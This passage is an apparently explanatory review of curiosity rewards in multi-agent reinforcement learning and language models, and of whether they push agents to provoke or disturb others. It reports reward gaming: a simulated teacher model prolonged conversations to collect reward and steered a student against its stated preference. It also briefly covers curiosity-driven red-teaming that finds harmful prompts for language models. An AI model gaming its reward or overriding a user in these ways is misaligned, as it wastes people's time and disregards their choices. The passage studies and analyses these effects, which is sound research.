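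The simplest curiosity reward was each agent's error in forecasting its own next observation. A joint reward gave every agent the same amount, based on the error in forecasting what the whole team would observe next. A minimum reward gave each agent the smallest error that any agent's forecaster made about that agent's situation, so an agent received little for finding something a teammate's forecaster could already predict. Delos Reyes and colleagues proposed adding the individual and joint errors. The table shows the final scores, where higher is better.

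| Curiosity reward | Same landmark, 2 agents | Same landmark, 4 agents | Different landmarks, 2 agents | Different landmarks, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Individual | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Joint | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Individual plus joint | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about 0.2 or 0.3, so the smaller gaps mean little. (For two agents with different landmarks, the paper also reports 0.68 for the combined reward in a separate comparison.)

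Individual curiosity helped when all the agents had to reach the same place, because they could find it separately. It didn't help two agents that had to split up, and four agents did worse with it than without it. According to Delos Reyes and colleagues, individually curious agents explore without regard to what their teammates have already learned. The joint reward takes the whole team into account, but an agent can't easily learn whether its own actions or a teammate's earned it.

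The joint reward could also encourage an agent to disturb its teammates, perhaps just by bumping into them, because it earns more when their observations are hard to predict. But a team whose members push each other away from the landmarks gets the same low score as one whose members wander off on their own, so the scores can't be used to distinguish provocation from distraction. Delos Reyes and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor coordination, which is more plausible because it also explains why the agents with individual curiosity did badly in the same version.

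### A smaller bonus in a game of tag

Curiosity rewards worked better in a game of tag much like Schäfer's predator–prey game. In *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL*, Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues (2025) adapted Never Give Up (NGU), which rewards an agent for reaching states unlike those it has visited in the same episode. In their simplified version, the agent's memory starts each episode empty, so familiar places become rewarding again. Over 15 runs, curious pursuers earned moderately more reward than ordinary ones and learned more steadily. They did best when they learned from a shared store of experience.

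Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Hernandez and colleagues gave task reward only for catching the evader, the kind of setting where curiosity also helped Schäfer's agents. They also used a curiosity weight of 0.1, which gave the highest and most stable returns of the four values they tried (0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1). Their evader followed a fixed program, whereas Schäfer's was still learning.

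Hernandez and colleagues also tried sharing novelty, so that a state stopped being new for everyone once k different pursuers had visited it. This worked about as well as separate memories when k was 1, but worse when k was 2 or 3. Taken literally, the rule lets a pursuer keep collecting the bonus in a place that no teammate has visited. The drop might therefore be due to distraction, which doesn't require other agents to react.

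The curious pursuers caught the evader more often, which was presumably worse for it. But catching it was their task, and the evader couldn't learn to avoid or punish them, so the experiment doesn't test provocation. It is evidence that a small curiosity bonus can stabilise training.

### Moving boxes and trapping opponents

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to break in. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained other agents with a curiosity reward instead and measured how far the agents and boxes moved.

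A count-based bonus produced the most movement when it counted only the positions of the boxes. The agent learned to move around its environment and regularly moved boxes to new places. The agent and the boxes both moved less when the count also included the boxes' rotation and velocity, or when it covered everything observed by one to three agents. RND did slightly better than counting with these full observations. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* describes the curious agents as moving objects about with no apparent direction.

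The earlier calculation about counting combinations predicts something similar, because an agent can collect a large bonus by standing still while its co-players wander around. But movement also fell for a lone agent once the count included more details about the boxes, so the effect didn't require other agents. The most likely explanation is that trivial variations in the full observation distracted the agent by providing the bonus it had previously earned by moving boxes. Baker and colleagues compared only the movement of agents and boxes, so their comparison couldn't distinguish a curious agent that kept ramming another from one that was simply active.

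Baker and colleagues did see agents push and trap each other, but without any curiosity reward. In a variant of the game, the seekers gained 3 points for each piece of food they collected and the hiders lost 3. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes while the seekers were still frozen at the start of the episode. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. When hiders also lost points for going near the walls at any time in the episode, they stayed closer to the middle and used a box to push the seekers into the corner.

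This attack was driven by task reward, and it worked because the seekers couldn't react. Ordinary competition can therefore produce plenty of pushes and blocked paths, so a raw count of them would be poor evidence that curiosity causes provocation. The count would have to be higher than in the same game without the curiosity bonus to support that claim.

Games that mix cooperation with competition are better tests, because agents can benefit as well as harm each other. Cleanup and Harvest, the apple games described earlier, have a beam for fining other agents, and an experimenter could count how often curious agents fire it. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment in both games and found no conclusive evidence that this changed the outcome. But its learning algorithm failed in Harvest, and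 the thesis did not tune the training settings, whereas Jaques and colleagues searched over many settings to get their improvements from an influence reward. The null result is therefore weak evidence about task performance and even weaker evidence about provocation.

### Curiosity aimed at a target

Some researchers deliberately use curiosity to disrupt agents and language models. *CuDA2* (2024) adds traitors to cooperative teams of simulated agents to study how vulnerable the teams are, and reports that curious traitors disrupt them at least as well as other attackers do. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) aims to find, before the public does, prompts that make a language model produce harmful text, and reports that adding curiosity uncovers a wider variety of them.

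In both cases, the designers had already rewarded the attackers for harming the target. Curiosity helped the attackers find ways to succeed, but it was not why they attacked. The attacks still show that exploring another agent's weaknesses can be an effective way to hurt it.

### Novelty in a model's own text

Most of the curiosity rewards now used to train language models don't involve another party that the model could provoke while it writes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual set-up. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and each action adds one token, meaning a word or part of a word. The environment just appends that token, and reward typically arrives only when the answer is complete.

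The survey divides curiosity rewards into those that measure the novelty of single tokens and those that measure the novelty of whole responses (trajectories). CD-RLHF, a token-level method, gives a prediction-error reward for tokens that are not among the model's most likely choices. Such rewards take little compute, but a model can increase them by writing nonsense. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, except that the model produces the noise itself.

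Rewards for whole responses are harder to exploit in this way. MERCI uses pseudo-counts to discourage a model from repeating the same reasoning, and i-MENTOR gives an RND-like bonus for unfamiliar reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. DACE and INTUITOR use confidence instead of novelty. DACE rewards certainty on easy problems and penalises it on hard ones, while INTUITOR uses the model's own certainty as the only reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody has compared these methods on the same benchmark, and that it is unclear whether the scores capture meaningful novelty in reasoning.

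The survey's descriptions of these rewards include no measurements of their effects on another party. Their most likely side effect is distraction, where the model writes something different but no more useful. A badly chosen reward weight could also make training unstable, as it can for agents in games.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* argues that rewards based on a model's own output shouldn't count as curiosity. On this view, a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, and choose actions for what it expects to learn from them. It also has to keep what it has learned after the conversation or episode has left its context. Current language-model agents use tools and see the results, but they generally choose actions to complete a task, and their weights don't change as they work.

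One objection is that a language model already learns during a conversation, because its predictions improve as evidence builds up in its context. The paper accepts that this can meet its requirements for predicting and updating. But the improvement doesn't determine what the agent does next, and it disappears with the context. The systems the paper considers closest to real curiosity investigate simulated environments and data sets, not people.

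The paper contains no experiments on other parties, but the distinction it draws is relevant to provocation. A model rewarded only for unusual text gains nothing from anyone's reaction. An agent that meets the paper's requirements and works with people would choose actions partly to learn from their responses. Building such agents could therefore make provocation more likely than it is with today's novelty bonuses, although this is conjecture.

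The paper also proposes a test for whether an agent acts in order to learn. The experimenter offers the agent actions with similar task value, checks whether it prefers the more informative one, and then checks whether the preference disappears without the intrinsic reward. This last step is close to setting β to zero for the robot that bangs on the door.

### A teacher rewarded for learning about its student

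In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model for learning about its user, who was simulated by a second language model. The first model played a teacher, and the second played a student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each reply from the student, a third model, the classifier, read the conversation and estimated the probability p of the student's true preference. The classifier didn't change during training.

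The teacher also got a task reward for the quality of the whole conversation. One of the curiosity rewards was the increase in p over the latest turn:

r_int = p_new − p_old

Another compared the current p with a random guess between the two preferences:

r_int = p_new − 1/2

Suppose the teacher asks the student at the start how it likes to learn, and the answer raises p from 0.5 to 1. The first formula gives the teacher a reward of 0.5 for that turn and nothing afterwards. The second gives 0.5 on every turn, for a total of 5 over a ten-turn conversation. Wan and colleagues multiplied the curiosity reward by 9, so the totals become 4.5 and 45.

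As expected from this arithmetic, teachers trained with the second formula tended to prolong conversations, and fewer conversations finished within the turn limit. Teachers rewarded for increases in the logarithm of p did not prolong conversations, because extra turns earned no additional reward. Wan and colleagues then had another language model compare each curious teacher with one trained on task reward alone. The table shows how often that model preferred the curious teacher.

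| Curiosity reward | Better suited to the student | Better conversation overall |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in p | 75% | 40% |
| Increase in the logarithm of p | 74% | 58% |
| Level of p on every turn | 63% | 41% |

The comparison of overall quality left out the student's preference, and this omission probably favoured the teacher without curiosity. The rewards based on p still clearly made teachers better at adapting to the student, and the logarithmic version did so without reducing the overall quality of the conversation.

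A reward for certainty had a worse effect. This reward depended on how sure the classifier was, whether or not it was right. If the classifier is 95% sure that a student prefers hands-on activities, the teacher receives a reward of about 0.49 nats even when the student actually prefers stories. The formula based on the level of p would give the teacher −0.45 in that case.

Teachers rewarded for certainty did best with students who preferred hands-on activities and worst with those who preferred stories. In one conversation, the student asked for stories and the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the teacher was trying to convince the classifier that the student belonged to one particular type. But teachers without any curiosity reward behaved similarly. Wan and colleagues mainly blame the task reward, which didn't account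 for the student's preference, so the reward for certainty may have failed to correct the problem rather than caused it.

Whether this was provocation depends on what determined the classifier's output. If it was the student's replies, because the student eventually went along with the hands-on lesson, the teacher was overriding the student's preference and earning reward from the reaction. If the teacher's own words were enough, the student's reaction made no difference and the bad lesson was a side effect. Wan and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities, but an experimenter could by removing the student's replies from the text given to the classifier.

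The longer conversations are a weaker example of provocation. They would waste a real student's time, but the teacher had often already learned the student's preference and earned its reward just by keeping the conversation going. The problem there is more a badly designed reward than provocation. An early question about how the student likes to learn isn't provocation in any useful sense either, since it takes little time and can lead to a better lesson.

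Of the studies of curiosity rewards for language models covered here, only this one and the red-teaming study measured anything about the other party. The red-teaming study checked whether its target produced harmful text, while this one measured the effect on the student indirectly. The simulated student had no reward that the teacher could reduce, and nobody tested how much it learned or whether people would find such a teacher annoying. Wan and colleagues also chose which version of each teacher to evaluate partly by the quality of its conversations, which may have excluded the most irritating versions from the comparison.

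## Reward designs that make provocation less attractive

Wan and colleagues' teachers prolonged conversations under one curiosity formula but not another, so a small change to a reward can remove an agent's reason to bother someone. Researchers have proposed larger changes, mostly to keep agents from chasing noise or getting in each other's way. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these changes reduces provocation, so for now their effect can only be inferred from the formulas.

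### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues take the prediction-error reward and subtract an estimate of the noise:

r_int = (ŝ′ − s′)² − η·σ̂²

One network with two outputs predicts the next state, ŝ′, and the squared error it expects from randomness alone, σ̂². During training, a large σ̂² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but adds a penalty of its own, so the network minimizes its total penalty by predicting a large σ̂² only for outcomes that it keeps getting wrong. The weight η sets how much of σ̂² to subtract.

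The first test used pairs of handwritten digits and no agent. The same image followed each 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 followed each 1. An ordinary forecaster kept producing much more reward for the random pairs, while subtraction made the rewards about equal. In simulated mazes with four or six rooms, agents could take an action that filled about half of their next observation with random numbers. Having this action available greatly reduced the number of states that ordinary prediction-error agents visited but hardly affected agents with subtraction.

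Mavor-Parker and colleagues also added a button to Super Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the game's picture with random photographs. Subtraction then did better than RND, inverse-dynamics features and plain prediction error, but without the button, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than subtraction.

If the sorting robot picks its reaction to a banged door at random, subtraction should remove the other robot's reward for provoking it after that other robot has learned the odds. The two video games used an η of 2, and at that value each random reaction would reduce the provoking robot's reward on average.

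Subtracting estimated noise from the curiosity reward can also steer an agent away from useful randomness. In the Atari game Bank Heist, a curious agent kept driving out of the maze and back in while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. With subtraction, the agent covered more of the maze but scored fewer points, since resetting the banks had happened to earn points. Mavor-Parker and colleagues add that the noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. A co-player's first retaliation is likely to be such a situation.

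### Retaliation that follows a rule

Subtraction doesn't help against a co-player that retaliates by a rule the agent can learn. Suppose the sorter remembers whether the robot banged or waited on each of the last three steps, and has one fixed reaction to a bang for each of the eight possible histories. There are four possible reactions, one of which is to jam the door on the robot's arm. The robot assigns all four equal probability until it has seen the reaction to a particular history, so the first bang after each history gives ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of surprise. Later bangs after the same history give none, because the robot remembers the reaction.

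An ideal noise filter subtracts only the surprise that would remain if the robot knew the rule. None would remain for these reactions, so the robot keeps all 1.39 nats. But the filter removes the 0.20 nats the robot used to get from watching the undisturbed sorter, because the sorter's occasional stops to recharge are random. The table shows how much more curiosity reward the robot gets from banging than from watching.

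| Sorter's reaction | No filter | Ideal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random every time, with known odds | 1.19 | 0 |
| Follows the rule, history not yet seen | 1.19 | 1.39 |
| Follows the rule, history already seen | −0.20 | 0 |

The filter makes a rule the robot has not yet learned more attractive. Suppose the curiosity weight β is 0.5, the robot loses 0.5 task points by going to the door, and it loses another 0.5 if its arm jams. A quarter of the reactions jam the arm, so the robot loses 0.625 points on average when it bangs the door. Without the filter, the extra surprise from banging is worth 0.59 points, so the robot does better to watch. With the filter, that surprise is worth 0.69 points, so the robot bangs the door.

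The robot stops once it has learned the rule, which takes at most eight surprising bangs here. If the sorter remembered ten steps instead of three, there would be 1,024 histories to learn.

Rewards for ensemble disagreement and learning progress have the same weakness, because they are meant to ignore only what an agent can't learn. They would ignore the sorter's reactions if the robot couldn't represent the rule behind them. A robot that predicted from the current camera image alone would treat the reactions as noise and stop seeking them, but it would never learn which bangs get its arm jammed.

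### Features that keep only what the agent can affect

Inverse-dynamics features mainly encode what the agent can affect. Using them removes the reward for noise the agent can't affect, but not the reward for provocation, because the agent can affect a co-player's reactions, just as it can change what a television shows when it has the remote control.

Agents with these features had trouble with such a television in the 2018 maze experiment, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in agents playing Mario and Space Invaders. The Bank Heist agent that kept resetting the banks also used these features.

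These features may even make provocation more attractive. If they drop the sorter's undisturbed routine, the robot earns no curiosity reward from watching, and the β at which banging a randomly reacting sorter becomes worthwhile falls from 0.42 to 0.36. The features could also make it harder for the robot to coordinate with the sorter. Because nothing the robot does affects when the sorter recharges, it may never learn the timing, and then it can't plan around those stops.

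### Calibrating curiosity by others' intentions

*Wonder Wins Ways* (Pan, Liu and Wang, 2025) adjusts an agent's curiosity using what it can infer about other agents. Its module, CERMIC, compresses the agent's situation and action into a short code that should help predict the next state. CERMIC also keeps a graph of the agents it has seen, with estimates of each one's behaviour and position, and uses the graph to adjust how much information the code may retain. It gives this adjustment less weight when the inferred intentions fit poorly with earlier ones and with recent task reward, as they often do early in training.

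The intrinsic reward is

r_int = √D_KL[belief after the step ‖ belief before it]

where the belief is about the module's own parameters. An agent therefore earns more from an observation that teaches the module more. Pan and colleagues prove that in a simplified, linear setting this reward stays close to a standard exploration bonus, which shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. In the experiments they used an approximation that compares the code with a fixed bell curve, and the proof doesn't show that this version shrinks.

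CERMIC was tested on 15 tasks in which reward was rare. Nine came from VMAS, a simulator for teams of robots, four from Melting Pot, and two from SMACv2, based on battles in the video game StarCraft II. Agents with CERMIC scored best or tied for best on 12 of the 15. For five of the tasks, the table compares MAPPO (a standard algorithm), the best of three other curiosity methods, and MAPPO plus CERMIC.

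| Task | MAPPO | Best other curiosity method | MAPPO with CERMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flocking | −0.37 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| Clean Up | 74.2 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| Chicken | 8.44 | 9.07 | 10.03 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4.93 | 5.52 | 6.74 |
| StarCraft battle (win rate) | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

CERMIC also scaled better to larger groups. In a task where agents balance an object together, each agent's contribution rose from 14.4 with two agents to 17.3 with eight. With a curiosity method designed for single agents, it went from 12.3 to 12.1. Pan and colleagues say the single-agent method leaves agents distracted by each other's behaviour even late in training.

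CERMIC is better at removing the reward for noise than the reward for provocation. Agents using CERMIC came close to each other more often than ordinary agents, and an encounter usually caused a jump in their curiosity reward. The formula doesn't distinguish between watching another agent and getting in its way. The good scores in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma suggest that the agents did each other little harm, but the paper's formal model gives all agents a shared task reward. If the experiments did so too, an agent that harmed a partner would have lowered its own reward.

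The main drawback is that the agents learn more slowly at first, because they have to work out each other's intentions from the little they can see. Training the intention model in advance made learning much faster.

### Rewarding agents for being predictable

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, turn curiosity around and reward an agent for behaving as its neighbours expect:

r_int = −(average over neighbours j of ‖o′ − f_j(o, a)‖)

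Here o′ is what the agent observes next, and f_j is neighbour j's forecast of it. An agent usually can't see its neighbours' forecasts, so it applies its own model to the part of the scene that it and the neighbour can both see. Against adversaries, it drops the minus sign from the formula, so it earns more when it defies their expectations.

The tests covered five games on a flat surface and one football drill, with five random seeds each. The table gives the average task reward when agents could see only what was near them. Curiosity and matching expectations each had two versions, and the table uses the better version of each for each task.

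| Task | No intrinsic reward | Curiosity | Matching expectations | Surprising adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all the goals | 139 | 134 | 156 | – |
| The same, with agents of different size and speed | 284 | 286 | 312 | – |
| Reach a goal without revealing it | 94 | 85 | 102 | 92 |
| Escape slower predators | −4.7 | −3.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| Keep adversaries away from a goal | 4.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
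| Score in a three-against-one football drill | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

Some of these gaps are within the margin of error, including those in the predator game and the football drill. In the first task, agents rewarded for matching expectations spread out over the goals, while agents without this reward tended to head for the same one. Ma and colleagues also report that the best version of their reward reached the top score achieved with the curiosity reward in about 35% fewer training steps on average across the five games, though the saving ranged from 3% to 70%.

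Between teammates, this design not only removes the reward for provoking an unpredictable reaction but also penalizes it. If the reward were minus the surprise in nats, the robot's reward would be 1.19 nats lower for banging on the randomly reacting sorter than for watching it. But the design doesn't protect a teammate that reacts predictably. Once the robot knows that the sorter always shuts the door, banging is less surprising than watching, so the reward for banging would be 0.20 nats higher. Trapping the sorter in a corner could increase the robot's reward in the same way.

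The version for adversaries confused them enough to produce the best average in three of the four competitive tasks, but it brings back the incentive to provoke. The agent uses its own model in place of the adversary's, so the formula in effect rewards the agent's prediction errors whenever an adversary is nearby. An adversary's unexpected reaction would therefore earn the agent reward.

Rewarding predictability can also hurt the team. Prey rewarded for matching expectations did worse than prey with no intrinsic reward. When the team of mixed agents grew from four to six, agents rewarded for curiosity scored 703 and those rewarded for matching expectations scored 647. Ma and colleagues suggest that mixed agents are harder to predict, so forecast errors distort the reward. They also think their tasks needed little exploration, and expect a harder problem such as search and rescue to need curiosity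 for the search and predictability for the rescue.

### Seeking only what the task needs

Lu and colleagues argue that an agent that wants to know everything may spend its life on irrelevant facts. They recall a point made by Howard in 1966: losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally likely. They propose giving the agent a learning target, such as the best policy, and valuing only information about that target. To measure how well an agent balances learning against reward, they use the information ratio:

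Γ = (expected reward given up)² / (information gained about the target)

A low ratio means that the agent learns a lot about its target for what it gives up.

This removes the reward for provocation whenever the information gained would make no difference to what the agent should do. For example, an agent that is unsure whether it faces tit-for-tat or grim trigger already knows that it should cooperate, so it would learn nothing about the target by defecting.

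The result is different if the co-player might cooperate unconditionally, because the agent could then exploit it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the co-player always cooperates, and that it otherwise plays grim trigger. Cooperating gives up a little expected reward and reveals nothing, so its ratio is infinite, whereas defecting has a finite ratio. An agent that picked the action with the lowest ratio would therefore defect and, at a discount factor of 0.9, expect 17.6 points, compared with 30 from cooperating throughout. This makes the ratio a poor guide when one experiment can do permanent damage.

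A narrow target can also make the agent miss something useful. Lu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the total reward an agent loses. One part of this limit grows with the amount of information in the target, and the other is what the agent would still lose after learning the target completely. A simpler target reduces the first part but may increase the second.

### Lowering the curiosity weight during training

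A designer can also keep the same curiosity reward but reduce its weight, β, over time. This works whether the co-player's reactions are random or follow a rule, provided that disturbing the co-player reduces the agent's other rewards. If β starts at 0.5 and halves every 10,000 steps, banging on the randomly reacting sorter stops being worthwhile after about 2,500 steps. If β starts at 2, this takes about 22,500 steps. The designer then has to keep training the robot for some time, or it may never unlearn the habit.

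If the robot loses nothing by disturbing the sorter, the weight has to reach zero. Lowering β also doesn't prevent provocation early in training, when a single defection could end cooperation with a co-player that never forgives. The method is therefore safer in a simulator that erases the co-players' memories between episodes than in a shared workplace.

A curiosity bonus that shrinks as the agent learns can grow again when a co-player changes its behaviour, leading to a new round of provocation. Reducing the bonus on a fixed schedule prevents this, but also removes the agent's incentive to explore the change.

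### Charging the agent for harm

The noise filters ignore what a reaction costs the co-player. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add the others' rewards to the agent's own, multiplied by what they call caring coefficients:

r = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + …

If the agent is unsure what another agent's reward is, it averages over the possibilities. For the curious robot with α₁ = 1, banging the door is better than watching only if

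β·(S_act − S_watch) > c + α₂h

where c is the robot's own cost and h is what the sorter loses. This applies equally to random, rule-following and fully predictable reactions. At β = 0.5, if each bang costs the sorter one point, a caring coefficient of about 0.1 is enough to stop the banging. At β = 2 it has to be about 1.9, so a designer who makes the robot more curious also has to make it more considerate.

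Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where two agents acted at the same time. Each had to build a box in a factory and leave, but there was only one key. The first agent learned by reinforcement, while the second followed a fixed program. Each step carried a one-point penalty.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the first agent did | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
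| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returned the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Let the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent lost 1 point by returning the key and spared the second agent a loss of 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 was enough to make it return the key. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent gave up 8 points to give the other 8, and the total didn't improve. In another example, the shortest way to an exit ran through a garden whose owner lost 20 points if anyone crossed it. With a coefficient of 10, the agent gave up 50 points to fence the garden off, which also forced a third agent to take a longer route.

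These agents weren't curious, and the second agent couldn't learn to retaliate. The method also requires an estimate of what others lose, in units comparable with the agent's own reward. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent project its own kinds of reward onto others, so it doesn't need their reward functions. A curious robot would have to leave curiosity out of that projection, or it might count the noise of the door as a benefit to the sorter.

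Penalties for inequality are a less exact substitute. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a reward with a "guilt" term, which penalises an agent for earning more than others, and an "envy" term, which penalises it for earning less. The guilt term can discourage an agent from harming a poorer co-player, but the envy term can encourage it to harm a richer one, because the envy penalty shrinks when the richer co-player loses reward.

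### Charges among several learners

It can be hard to tell which of several learners caused a loss. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that research on side effects had studied single agents, and that feedback on joint actions doesn't directly identify the agent responsible.

*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of a Pigovian tax, such as a carbon tax, which makes people pay for the harm they do to others. A central planner sees the whole environment and every agent's action, and sets a tax rate and an allowance for each agent at each step. The planner is also a reinforcement learner, and its reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. The other agents learn from their own rewards after tax.

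In one test of the tax, an agent could earn 10 points by opening a door, but only while one or two others held a lever, and agents lost a point each time they changed position. Ordinary learners failed because none would hold the lever. With the tax, they learned to escape in a single step. Hua and colleagues also tested the tax in Cleanup with two and five agents. With five, it did better than both an influence reward and the combination of curiosity and empowerment from the Utrecht thesis. In one five-agent episode, two agents only picked apples and were taxed heavily, one only cleaned and received large allowances, and two did some of each.

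This is good evidence that charges can work among several learning agents, but the taxed agents had no curiosity reward. The version of Cleanup described also had a beam for cleaning but none for fining others, so agents had little opportunity to retaliate.

A curiosity reward for defecting could outweigh even a penalty equal to the co-player's whole loss. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 points and the co-player loses 3. With the penalty, defecting leaves the agent 1 point worse off than cooperating. A curiosity reward of 1 point makes up the difference, and a larger one leads the agent to defect.

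The planner also has to observe every agent, which is rarely possible outside a simulator, and Hua and colleagues leave a decentralised version to future work. A designer using the planner with curious agents would need to exclude curiosity rewards from the total it maximises. Otherwise, the planner would have no incentive to tax a robot whose curiosity reward from banging the door was larger than the sorter's loss.
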